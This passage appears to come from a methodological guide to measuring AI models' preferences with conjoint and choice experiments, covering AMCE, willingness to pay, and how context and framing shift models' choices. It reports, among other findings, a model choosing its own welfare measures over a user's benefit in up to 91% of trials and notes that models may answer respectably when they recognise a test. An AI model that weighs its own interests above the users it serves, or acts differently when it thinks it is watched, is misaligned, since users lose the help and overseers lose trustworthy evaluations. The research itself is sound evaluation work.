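The features simply add, yet in each row a one-feature test in the wrong background would find no effect. Keeling's main objection to the additive model rests on a similar contrast, between acts that either of two reasons can justify and acts that need both. He shows that if the cut-off is fixed at zero, and the absence of a reason counts against an act as much as its presence counts for it, the model can account for one kind of act but not the other. In a choice experiment, the cut-off is the score of the alternative, so the experimenter can move it by changing the alternative. A null result is much more informative if it holds with both a stronger and a weaker alternative.

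### What makes a one-feature test trustworthy

Varying one feature works as a test only if that feature can vary separately from the others. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, argues that in causal testing generally, the method of varying one factor is demonstrably sound for systems whose causes can vary separately, given some natural assumptions, but that not all causal systems are like this. Some lists of features aren't either. For example, a number can't be a multiple of 10 without being even. Before building a table of feature combinations, the experimenter should check that every cell describes a possible option.

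The best protection against the additive fallacy is to repeat the test in different backgrounds. Using many base tasks is not enough if they all share the same background. Twenty letters to translate, none with a deadline, would give a precise estimate of the effect for translation without time pressure but no information about urgent translation. The experimenter should include backgrounds that could plausibly weaken or reverse the effect. For difficulty, candidates include a close deadline, serious consequences for a mistake, a user who has asked for a quick answer, and a harmful purpose, since a system that avoids harm may find a harder harmful task even less appealing.

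Consistent results in a few backgrounds leave plenty of room for exceptions. Suppose the experimenter draws $k$ backgrounds at random from a large collection, and the effect reverses in a share $q$ of that collection. The chance of drawing no reversals is

$$(1-q)^k.$$

With 10 backgrounds, the chance of seeing no reversal falls below 5% only when $q$ is above about 26%. So ten consistent results are compatible with reversals in a quarter of all backgrounds, even if the experimenter measures every effect perfectly. With 30 backgrounds, the threshold for $q$ falls to about 10%. The formula doesn't apply to backgrounds that the experimenter picked by hand, but picking the ones most likely to reverse the effect is usually a quicker way to find a reversal if there is one.

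The experimenter should report the effect in each background, with its margin of error and the scale used, because an average of +0.05 would hide both effects in the 2×2 table. If the effect unexpectedly reverses in one background out of twenty, the experimenter should check it with new trials, since it could easily be a false positive.

The conclusion should then name the backgrounds tested, as in "Difficulty made translation more attractive when there was no deadline, and less attractive when the deadline was an hour away." This wording lets readers see which cases remain untested, such as a deadline of a week or a task other than translation. "The system prefers difficult tasks" goes far beyond the translation results. A null result should be reported with the same detail, as in "Difficulty changed the win rate by less than 10 points in idle translation, against alternatives of three different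 strengths." Concluding from this that the system is indifferent to difficulty would be a guess about every other task.

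## Varying several features together

A *conjoint* experiment repeats a test in many backgrounds at once. The experimenter lists the features of interest and builds every option by picking a level of each feature at random. One trial might offer a hard, urgent, politely worded translation against an easy, idle, curt one, and the next trial might offer any other two combinations. Hard tasks therefore turn up with every kind of deadline and tone, and so do easy ones. (*Factorial* is the general name for designs that combine the levels of several features.)

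Marketing researchers introduced conjoint analysis in the early 1970s to study what consumers want from products. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains which causal effects such experiments can identify. In one of its examples, Americans acted as immigration officials and chose between two applicants at a time, whose profiles varied in nine features, including education, profession and country of origin. An earlier experiment by other researchers had changed an immigrant's name, face and country together, so researchers could not tell which of the three had affected people's attitudes.

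Conjoint experiments with language models began with moral dilemmas. The Moral Machine website had asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, varying features such as the number and age of the victims. Starting in 2023, researchers gave the same kind of dilemma to models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. More recent studies use hotel bookings and life stories.

Options with many features also make the purpose of the experiment harder to guess. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that people worry less about giving the respectable answer when a profile offers several reasons for any choice. The same may be true of a model that would recognise a side-by-side comparison as a test of harm.

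### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues call the quantity they estimate the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. To calculate it for difficulty, the experimenter would:

1. Fix a background, meaning the task's other features and all the features of the alternative. Subtract the easy version's win rate from the hard version's.
2. Do the same in every other background.
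3. Average the differences, giving each background a stated weight.

As a formula, with $b$ for the background and $w(b)$ for its weight,

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_b w(b)\,\big[P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{hard},b)-P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{easy},b)\big].$$

Each bracket is a one-feature test, but the experimenter doesn't have to run them all. If the features vary at random and independently, hard and easy tasks appear with the same mix of backgrounds, apart from chance. The win rate of all the hard tasks minus that of all the easy ones then estimates the AMCE. This works even if the features' effects aren't additive or the system isn't maximising anything.

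The method requires three conditions. First, earlier questions must not affect later answers, so each trial needs a new conversation. Second, the order of the two options must not affect the choice, which the experimenter can check by running both orders. Third, every combination of features included in the average must have some chance of appearing.

Varying features together can require far fewer trials than testing them separately. Suppose the experimenter has five yes-or-no features and 800 trials, each offering a randomly built task against the same alternative. Every trial helps estimate all five effects. Each estimate compares about 400 tasks with the feature to 400 without, so its standard error is about $\sqrt{0.5/400}$, or 0.035. Splitting the 800 trials among five one-feature tests would leave 80 per version and raise the standard error to 0.079.

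Interactions take more data to estimate than average effects. To test whether urgency changes the effect of difficulty, the experimenter estimates the effect separately in idle and urgent tasks and subtracts one from the other. With 800 trials, the standard error of that difference is 0.07, twice that of an average effect. The reversal in the translation tasks, a difference of 0.50, would be obvious. A difference of 0.10 would need about 1,600 trials to pass the usual 95% threshold.

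When both options are random, an average effect can understate a preference. Half the time, both options have the same level of a yes-or-no feature, so that feature can't determine the choice. For example, a system that always picks the harder task when the two differ in difficulty will have an average effect of only 0.5.

### Choosing the mix of combinations

Difficulty raised the win rate of idle translation tasks by 0.30 and lowered that of urgent ones by 0.20. The average effect depends on how many tasks of each kind go into it:

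| Share of tasks that are urgent | Calculation | Average effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.20 | +0.20 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 60% | 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.20 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.20 | −0.10 |

The system's preferences are the same in every row. A literary publisher's translations are mostly idle and a newsroom's are mostly urgent, so they need different averages, and neither should rely on the +0.05 that comes from weighting the two kinds equally.

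De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made every level of every feature equally likely. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested this as a default unless there was a strong reason to prefer another mix, but warned that the choice matters.

How often each value of a feature appears can change an experiment's result. Ono and Burden asked 1,583 people to choose between pairs of candidates who varied in 13 features, and found that being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's chances (−0.09 percentage points). But the experiment gave the values of each feature equal weight, which made two-thirds of the Republican candidates neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Of 296 actual Republican legislators, de la Cuesta and colleagues could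 classify only three that way. When they reweighted the profiles to resemble the Congress of the time, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

The equal-weight average differs from the average for the intended use only if the feature interacts with others and the intended mix isn't uniform. If difficulty had the same effect whatever the other features were, any mix would give the same average. For presidential candidates, the two averages were similar because gender interacted little with the other features.

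De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three ways to build the right mix into the experiment:

- **Copy whole combinations.** If 15% of real tasks are hard, urgent and polite, so are 15% of the tasks in the experiment. This needs detailed data on real tasks.
- **Copy each feature's frequency separately.** If 80% of real tasks are urgent and 30% are hard, each feature follows its own percentage, independently of the others. This needs less data, but gives the right average only if no interaction involves three or more features.
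- **Copy the background only.** The feature under study appears at each level equally often, and the other features follow the real mix. This is usually the most efficient design when a single feature is of interest.

An experimenter who has already used equal weights can reweight the results, at some cost in precision. If half the tasks in the experiment were urgent but only 20% of real ones are, each idle task gets a weight of 1.6 and each urgent one 0.4. The effective sample size is

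$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2},$$

which turns 800 trials into about 590. If five independent background features all need the same correction, only about 170 are left.

If the AI system is already in use, the evaluator can take the mix from usage records. Before release, the evaluator can calculate the average under several plausible mixes and see whether the conclusion changes. Even with the right mix, the average can hide a dangerous exception. If a model favours harm only in one combination of features that makes up 0.1% of its work, that combination will barely affect the average. An evaluator worried about such a combination should test it directly and report the result separately.

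### When the average and the majority disagree

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) show that the AMCE can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference, because it gives more weight to people for whom the feature decides more choices. They therefore criticise the common practice of reading a positive AMCE to mean that most people prefer the feature.

For example, suppose ten voters choose between candidates who vary at random in party and military service. Six of the voters like veterans, but only use military service to decide between candidates of the same party. The other four reject any veteran who faces a non-veteran, and use party only to break ties. Being a veteran raises a candidate's chance of getting a vote from each of the six by 0.25, and lowers it by 0.50 for each of the four. The average effect is

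$$0.6 \times 0.25 - 0.4 \times 0.50 = -0.05,$$

although 60% of voters prefer veterans.

*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. An earlier version, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, explains that the AMCE measures a feature's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, however strong or varied the voters' preferences are. In the example, veterans would get 5 percentage points less of the vote than non-veterans, on average across all the opponents they might face. But in a contest between two candidates of the same party, the veteran would win by six votes to four. Both sides are right, since the average effect on vote share and the majority's preference are different quantities.

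The same problem arises when a single model, tested in ten contexts, takes the place of the voters. In six contexts, it might use difficulty only as a tie-breaker, favouring hard tasks. In the other four, it might refuse hard tasks whenever an easy one is available. An average effect of −0.05 would correctly predict that the model picks slightly fewer hard tasks overall, but it would give the wrong direction for most contexts.

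Evaluators have less excuse for reporting only the average effect of a feature when they study a model than when they survey people. Each person in a survey answers perhaps ten questions, too few to estimate that person's preferences precisely. A model can answer thousands of questions in every context, so the evaluator can estimate the feature's effect in each context and report every estimate.

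### Willingness to pay

If price is one of the features, the experimenter can express the value of the others in money. This usually involves a *multinomial logit* model, which gives each option a score made up of its features:

$$U = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots + \beta_{\text{price}}\times\text{price}.$$

The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}}.$$

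With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with scores calculated from features. Many studies also add a constant to the score of the option in one position to account for order bias.

*Willingness to pay* for a feature is the price increase that would exactly cancel its appeal:

$$\text{WTP}_k = \frac{\beta_k}{-\beta_{\text{price}}}.$$

The minus sign is there because a higher price normally lowers the score. If breakfast adds 0.6 to a room's score and each extra dollar takes away 0.03, the willingness to pay for breakfast is 0.6/0.03, or $20. (Asking a model to name a price directly is a different method and may give a different answer.)

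Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used this method on hotel rooms. Six features and five prices gave 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices. In the prompt, they told the model that a user relied on it to make all their decisions. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, first with the options in their original order and then swapped. The last column gives results for people from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues.

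| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |

All three models paid more than people for club access and free cancellation, and less for the view, in both orders. The exact amounts are less reliable. Llama's figure for the view fell by more than half when the order changed, while GPT-4o's tripled, so the experiment can't show which of the two models values the view more.

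The prices in the experiment also limit what the figures can mean. The cheapest and most expensive rooms differed by only HK$1,600, so Llama's HK$1,874 for club access is an extrapolation. When Reusens and colleagues said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini's figure for club access rose to HK$92,562. The figure is so large because it is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, which had fallen almost to zero. Reporting that price hardly affected Gemini's choices would be more informative.

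When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini instead chose the cheapest room every time, so the logit model had no trade-offs from which to estimate willingness to pay. Smaller price gaps might have revealed some. The narrowest gap between different prices was HK$400, and a model that rejects a refundable booking at HK$400 extra might still choose it at HK$20 extra.

Reporting a single willingness to pay for each feature also assumes that the features don't interact on the logit scale. This is doubtful for the hotel rooms, because club access came with evening cocktails, which could make free wine and beer in the minibar less attractive. The experimenter can check by adding an interaction term for the two features and, if it matters, report what the minibar is worth with and without club access.

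### Comparing models

*PriceBench* extends the hotel test to 29 models, with 3,600 choices among two or three New York hotels, each shown in two orders. Five small models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, and another failed to give usable answers, leaving 23 to compare. Reusens and colleagues also dropped four smaller models, partly because they consistently picked the first option. This bias is worth checking for before interpreting any coefficient.

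The remaining models differed greatly in their estimated response to price when choosing between two hotels. If the hotels were identical except that one cost 10% more, these estimates imply that GPT-5.4 would choose the more expensive one 34% of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B 49% of the time. Estimates from choices among three hotels imply a much smaller gap for the same pair, 39% and 45%. A logit model should give the same coefficients either way, so at least part of the apparent difference between the models depends on how many hotels were offered.

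Several models slightly preferred hotels in the second or third price band to those in the cheapest band. *PriceBench* suggests that the models treat a very low price as a sign of poor quality. If so, price is partly a quality feature, and a single price coefficient underestimates how much the models dislike paying. *PriceBench* found this pattern because it also estimated a separate effect for each of ten price bands.

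Models that responded strongly to price also tended to respond strongly to review scores. This may just be because those models chose more consistently, which makes every coefficient larger. Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives willingness to pay and removes most of this effect, so willingness to pay is a better basis for comparing models than the raw coefficients.

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses ratios for this reason to compare GPT-5.4 with people. The researchers wrote 28 life stories and randomly varied five features within them: income, age at death, year of birth, hardship at work and good health. GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans then chose between the same 21,270 pairs of lives. The researchers divided each feature's coefficient by the coefficient for income.

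When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued a longer life about 45% more highly than people did, relative to income, and gave about 31% less weight to hardship at work. Neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, it gave a longer life about 127% more weight than people did and hardship about 75% more, and the difference for a longer life was significant. Yet reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which life a person would choose, so a model can predict choices well and still get the trade-off between two features wrong.

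The prompt began by telling GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. As intended, the study therefore measures how well the model predicts Americans' preferences, not which life the model would favour without that role. Using the design to study a model's own preferences would require removing that instruction.

### Combinations, exclusions and wording

The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Another experiment by Hainmueller and colleagues described presidential candidates by eight features, six with six levels and two with two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates. Their 311 respondents saw at most 3,732 of them, or 2%. That is enough to estimate average effects, because each level of each feature appeared hundreds of times. But it is too few to measure most combinations individually, so a rare exception could easily go unnoticed.

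Ten features have 45 possible two-way interactions and 120 three-way ones, so some will look significant by chance. The experimenter should list the interactions that matter most before seeing the data.

Some combinations of features make no sense. Hainmueller and colleagues excluded doctors without a college education from their immigration experiment because nobody could meaningfully judge such a profile. As a result, the average effect of being a doctor rather than a cleaner applies only to applicants with at least some college education. The exclusion also makes profession and education correlated, so the experimenter has to compare doctors with equally educated cleaners, not with all cleaners.

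Another solution is to choose ranges that keep every option believable. In the life stories, Abdel Haq and colleagues let income vary only from two-thirds to four-thirds of what is typical for the character's occupation. They also calculated the year of birth from the year of death and the age at death, because the three can't vary independently.

Randomisation separates only the features that the experimenter randomises. *PriceBench* gave each hotel a new price, review score and cancellation policy each time it appeared, but left its brand and neighbourhood unchanged. GPT-5.4 seemed to prefer Wyndham hotels strongly enough to choose them over otherwise equal independent hotels about 90% of the time. But only five of the 179 hotels were Wyndhams, and one of them is conveniently located near Penn Station, so the preference might track location rather than brand.

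A feature's measured value also depends on the words used to describe it. Reusens and colleagues described most features in a few words, but their description of club access mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without that detail, willingness to pay for club access fell by about half in all three models. A longer description of the harbour view, which mentioned celebrities' boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

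Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this by describing their rooms more generously. But the experiment doesn't show that length itself adds value. Breakfast and cocktails are real benefits, and a model given only "access to the hotel club" has to infer what the club offers. Padding the short version with the club's location and its manager's name would help separate the effect of length from that of content.

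For a study of tasks, the safest approach is to write several descriptions of each level of a feature, some short and some long, and pick among them at random. Wording then becomes another feature in the design, and the experimenter can check whether difficulty still affects preferences when the hard task has the shorter description.

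## Measuring preferences across contexts

A conjoint experiment can randomise every feature of the options and still test the system in only one context. To find out whether the results hold in other contexts, such as drafting a news article or advising a client, the experimenter changes the context and keeps the options the same.

### Rewording, changing the context and changing the question

Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. "Which task would you prefer?" and "Which task would you rather do?" mean the same thing, so a system that answers them differently is responding to the phrasing. But a change of context can be a good reason to choose differently. For example, a system might choose a technical explanation of a tax rule for an accountant and a simple one for a teenager because it aims to help both understand.

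Researchers can distinguish a rewording from a change of context by asking whether someone with fixed values who understood both prompts would have any reason to answer them differently. It is best to decide this before seeing the results, because almost any shift in the answers can look reasonable afterwards.

Rewording a prompt can also change the question it asks. Anthropic reran its tournament of 3,600 tasks on Claude Mythos Preview with several versions of the prompt. The standard version told the model that the choice was entirely up to it. One alternative was more casual and didn't require the model to do the task it chose. Another described a shared queue in which other agents would complete the leftover tasks. Three more asked which task seemed most enjoyable, most engaging or most helpful. The task rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 across all the versions except "most helpful",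 whose ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the ranking of what the model preferred.

Anthropic concludes that the preferences are fairly robust to rewording, and that what the model wants to do differs from what it considers most helpful. The second conclusion makes sense only if asking what is "most helpful" is a different question, not a rewording. But some of the other versions also change the question. If the model has to do the task, it has a reason to avoid tedious work, and if the tasks are in a shared queue, someone will do the rejected one anyway.

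It would help to know how well two runs of the same prompt agree, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they agreed at 0.90, dividing the correlations by 0.90 would remove the effect of noise and give 0.81 to 0.99 for most versions and 0.53 for "most helpful".

Anthropic also measured internal activity that it associates with particular emotions. Under the standard, casual and "most enjoyable" prompts, tasks that activated "awestruck" tended to rank highly. Under "most helpful", the strongest correlation was with "desperate". The helpfulness ranking may therefore track how badly the user needs help. A test that varies only that need could check this.

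### Comparing context with noise

A test of context has five steps:

1. Fix the text of the options.
2. Write the contexts, including the ones the system will meet in use. The bare question should be one of them.
3. Write several paraphrases of each context.
4. Run every pair of options in both orders, several times per paraphrase.
5. Compare the shift between contexts with the shift between paraphrases of one context, and with the shift between repeated runs of one prompt.

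Many studies skip the third step, which can make a quirk of phrasing look like an effect of context. Extra trials can't make up for too few paraphrases, just as they can't make up for too few base tasks. Suppose win rates are near 0.5 and vary between paraphrases with a standard deviation of 0.06. With 200 trials of a single wording per context, the standard error of the difference between two contexts is 0.10. Spreading the same 200 trials over five wordings reduces it to 0.06. A shift of 0.15 between contexts would then be significant at the usual 95% level with five wordings but not with one.

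It also helps to include a context that should make no difference, such as the unrelated software work that Mazeika and colleagues placed before their questions. If this context changes the choices as much as "You are writing a news article" does, the news prompt's effect has little to do with news.

Most contexts differ in several ways. Asking for a video script rather than a school essay changes the tone, the audience and the speaker. If the system's choices shift, the experimenter can vary each of these separately, just as they would vary the features of an option.

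### Five contexts and 1.2 million choices

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It presented the same choices in five contexts to five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the contexts, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog (vlog). A line before the options named the writing task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The fifth context, called neutral, was just the question.

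About half of the 1.2 million choices were between countries. Kerche, Zook and Graham had concluded from GPT-4o mini's answers that ChatGPT systematically favours the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such a bias persists when the context changes. They used seven countries from the Global North and eight from the Global South, and asked six questions about each pair. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy.

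A model's choices on the same question differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of the 300 comparisons, which covered every pair of contexts for each model and question. Chance alone would produce significant differences in about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15.

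Noise was measured on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Rewording the context lines changed the model's choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, which is about what chance would produce. Changing the context itself changed the choices significantly in 22 of 60. This is good evidence that the context effect is real in this model, though it relies on a single rewording of each context.

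The next table shows how strongly Llama 3.3 70B favoured the Global North on matters of taste. Each figure is the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones, so zero means no bias and 7.5 means every northern country ranked above every southern one.

| Context | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
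| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Most of the variation between contexts comes from the vlog. The other four contexts differ by about half a position, which is not much more than the third of a position that the vlog result moved when it was reworded. Relative to its own average, each of the five models moved towards the Global South in the vlog context and towards the North in the neutral one. Overall, though, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the South on matters of taste.

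A statistically significant difference can also be very small. Claude's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in 6 of the 10 pairs of contexts. But Trhlik and colleagues counted only answers that stayed the same when the order of the countries was swapped, and among those, Claude always chose the same country in 104 of the 105 country pairs, whatever the context. The exception was Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are close.

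When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, without a reasoning step, the number of significant differences rose from 22 to 41, but the difference in northern bias between the neutral and vlog contexts fell from 2.01 positions to 0.97. Immediate answers were more consistent, which makes small shifts easier to detect.

### Stable rankings and unstable exchange rates

The rest of the choices were between 50 outcomes, most of them adapted from *Utility Engineering*. They included gaining or owing money, averting a death in one of seven regions, saving animals, giving an AI more power, and nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues tried every pair 20 times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each context.

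Rankings were broadly stable across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom in every context. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Rankings of world events changed least, while those of animal welfare and human life changed more. For the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above averting a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog context and for none in the other three contexts.

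The paper's best-known figure is 2.47, the factor by which exchange rates between outcomes shift across contexts. To calculate these rates, Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a score of zero in every context and divided one outcome's score by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median pair shifted by a factor of 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 in Claude, and the average of the five models' medians is 2.47.

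This comparison has no noise baseline. The largest of five ratios will exceed the smallest even if they differ only because of measurement error. With an error of about 20% in each ratio, five measurements of the same quantity would typically span a factor of 1.6. The errors are probably smaller than that for most outcomes, since each score rests on 980 choices per context. But dividing by a score close to zero magnifies any error, which may be why a tenth of the pairs shifted by a factor of 22 or more, averaged across the models. An experimenter could measure the noise by calculating the same figure from five sets of trials in one context.

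The ratios also depend on how highly the model rates "no change". Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the ratio is 2. If writing a Reddit post makes "no change" less attractive by 1, A scores 3 and B scores 2, and the ratio falls to 1.5 even though the preference between A and B hasn't changed. This may have happened with Mistral, which ranked "no change" much lower in the Reddit context.

The figure also does not mean that a model would trade 2.47 times as many lives in one context as in another. A ratio of scores equals an exchange rate only if doubling the amount of a good doubles its score, but Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves.

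Qwen's median shift was 1.36 without reasoning, compared with 2.33 with reasoning in the paper's main results and 2.47 in its appendix. Trhlik and colleagues take the drop to mean that reasoning amplifies the effect of context. This is plausible, but reasoning could also have added noise to the ratios. The evidence that exchange rates depend on context is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence for the country rankings.

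### Who is asking

A single sentence about the person asking can affect which preferences a model expresses. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which changes to its own situation it would like, then asked it to choose between one of those changes and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Anthropic compared a plain version of the question with one from someone on "the Anthropic model welfare team" and one that included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

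The system card is inconsistent about the results. It first gives 83% as the share of trials in which Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure when the welfare team asked. Later, it gives 91% for the welfare team and 83% for the note about training. The first version is probably right, because it matches the pattern in the other two models:

| | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
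|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% (probably) | 91% (probably) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

On either version, the framing shifted Mythos Preview's answers by up to 32 percentage points. Rewording can't easily explain this, because when Anthropic varied the wording and the order of the options, the model's answer differed from its majority answer in only 8% of trials.

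The welfare team's involvement could be a good reason for the model to answer differently, since that team might act on the answer. The note about training is harder to interpret because it steers the model toward one of the options. A useful control would be a note that training may lead models to *overstate* their own welfare. If this note lowered the rate by as much as the original note raised it, the model would mostly be following the hint.

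The three models kept the same order under every framing. The alternative offered also made a large difference. When the welfare team asked Mythos Preview to choose between a welfare measure and avoiding a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, it picked the welfare measure only 12% of the time.

### Dividing money

Economic games make it easier to see when a change of context justifies a different choice. Cook and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a Federal Reserve series in January 2026, had open-weight models play a version of the *dictator game*. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a purely selfish Player A should offer nothing.

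The researchers described the game in three ways. In the first-person version, the user and the model divided the money between them. In the third-person version, the model read about two players and took the role of Player A. In the adviser version, it recommended an offer to Player A. These are the estimated offers, as a share of the pot, when the prompt didn't ask for a reason:

| | Adviser | First person | Third person |
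|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 4 Scout could have the same values in all three versions, because an adviser who recommends keeping the money is serving the client, while a player who shares it is being fair. The gap between the first- and third-person versions is harder to explain, because the model is Player A in both. One difference is that the user is the recipient in the first-person version. But a simple wish to please the user can't explain the gap, because Maverick offered the user more than it offered Player B, while Mistral Small 3.2 offered the user less.

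In a second game, used as a control, Player B chooses which share to take, so an even split is best for whoever divides the pot, whether they are selfish or fair. Every model in this test divided the pot roughly evenly, whatever the description. The descriptions therefore mattered much more when fairness and self-interest conflicted, which makes it unlikely that they simply confused the models.

Cook and colleagues also found two ways to reliably make the models keep more of the money. One was to disguise the game, for example as a currency exchange. The other was to use *control vectors*, which alter a model's internal activity directly. Telling a model to adopt a persona had less effect.

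The disguise may have changed which game the models recognised rather than what they valued. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer of 40% by explaining that players commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the dictator game a refusal costs Player A nothing.

### Three readings of the shifts

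One reading is that a model has a single set of values and each test measures it with some noise. *Utility Engineering* models preferences this way, treating inconsistent choices as random variation. The stable orders of the 50 outcomes and of the Claude models in the welfare tests support this reading. But this reading can't explain why context changed Llama's country rankings far more often than rewording did, or why five models all moved in the same direction in the vlog context.

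Trhlik and colleagues instead describe a family of preferences, one for each context. They suggest that models learn different values from different kinds of text, and that a context brings out the values that go with it. This could explain why Claude ranked owing money and a housing crash higher when writing a Reddit post, a shift that is hard to justify on principle. But they didn't test where the preferences came from.

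It is also possible that a model's values stay the same but rightly lead to different choices in different contexts, as with the adviser. The danger with this reading is that someone can always invent a justification after seeing the shift. Dietrich and List's result, that any explanation with shifting concerns has an equivalent with fixed ones, means that the choices already recorded can't settle the matter. Predictions for new contexts can help:

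| Test | One noisy set of values | Separate preferences for each context | Stable values that respond to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the contexts with new wording | Shift disappears or changes direction | Shift recurs | Shift recurs |
| Remove the supposed reason for the shift | No systematic effect | Shift remains | Shift shrinks |
| Predict choices in a new context | Scores from the old contexts work | Scores and general rules both fail | A rule written in advance works |

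In the dictator game, the experimenter could remove the supposed reason for recommending a low offer by telling the model that its client cares about fairness. If the model is serving the client, the share it recommends giving should rise towards half.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* includes a version of the third test. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers in one setting, then used those preferences to predict how the models would play several games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Errors that all go in the same direction are unlikely to be noise, but they fit both of the other readings, since a game may give a player good reasons to keep money.

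It is also unclear whose preference the model is expressing. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's own preferences from a change in what it predicts the user expects. They argue that their conclusion holds either way, which is true of the claim that the measurements depend on context. But a vlog script has to be in the presenter's voice, so the model may have chosen the country it predicted a vlogger would choose. Researchers could check this by asking the model for its own choice before asking for the script. If the shift towards the Global South disappears, it was probably a product of writing the script.

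### Reporting the results

Any claim about a preference should name the context. For example, "Mythos Preview chose welfare measures over minor help 59% of the time when asked plainly, and up to 91% of the time under other framings" is better than "Mythos Preview prefers welfare measures to minor help," which leaves out how often it chose them and how the framing changed that rate.

Evaluators need to name the neutral prompt too, because it is also a context. In the study of 50 outcomes, it was the second most unusual of the five contexts, after the Reddit post. An evaluator who uses only the neutral prompt may therefore get results far from typical.

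A paper that reports the range across contexts should also report the number of contexts, because adding more can only widen the range. It should also report the range across paraphrases of a single context.

The direction of a preference can also be more consistent across contexts than its size. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the Global North on matters of taste in all five contexts, but the size of the bias varied fourfold. An evaluator can report the direction with some confidence for these kinds of writing in English, but Trhlik and colleagues did not test legal, medical or research writing, or any other language.

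## Testing whether the choices are consistent with one another

A system may have good reasons to choose differently when it advises a client than when it writes a video script, but contradictory choices within a single context are harder to justify. If a system picks a hard task over an easy one and then reverses its choice when asked the same question again, it may have no stable preference for a feature to explain.

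The checks below run from least to most demanding. Each needs a chance baseline, which is the score a system would get by answering at random. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a 95% pass rate is impressive.

### Repetition and option order

A system passes the weakest check if it picks the same option when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the options. It fails if, for example, it is offered a sonnet and a limerick and picks whichever comes first. A system that chooses at random between two options gives the same answer both times in half of such tests.

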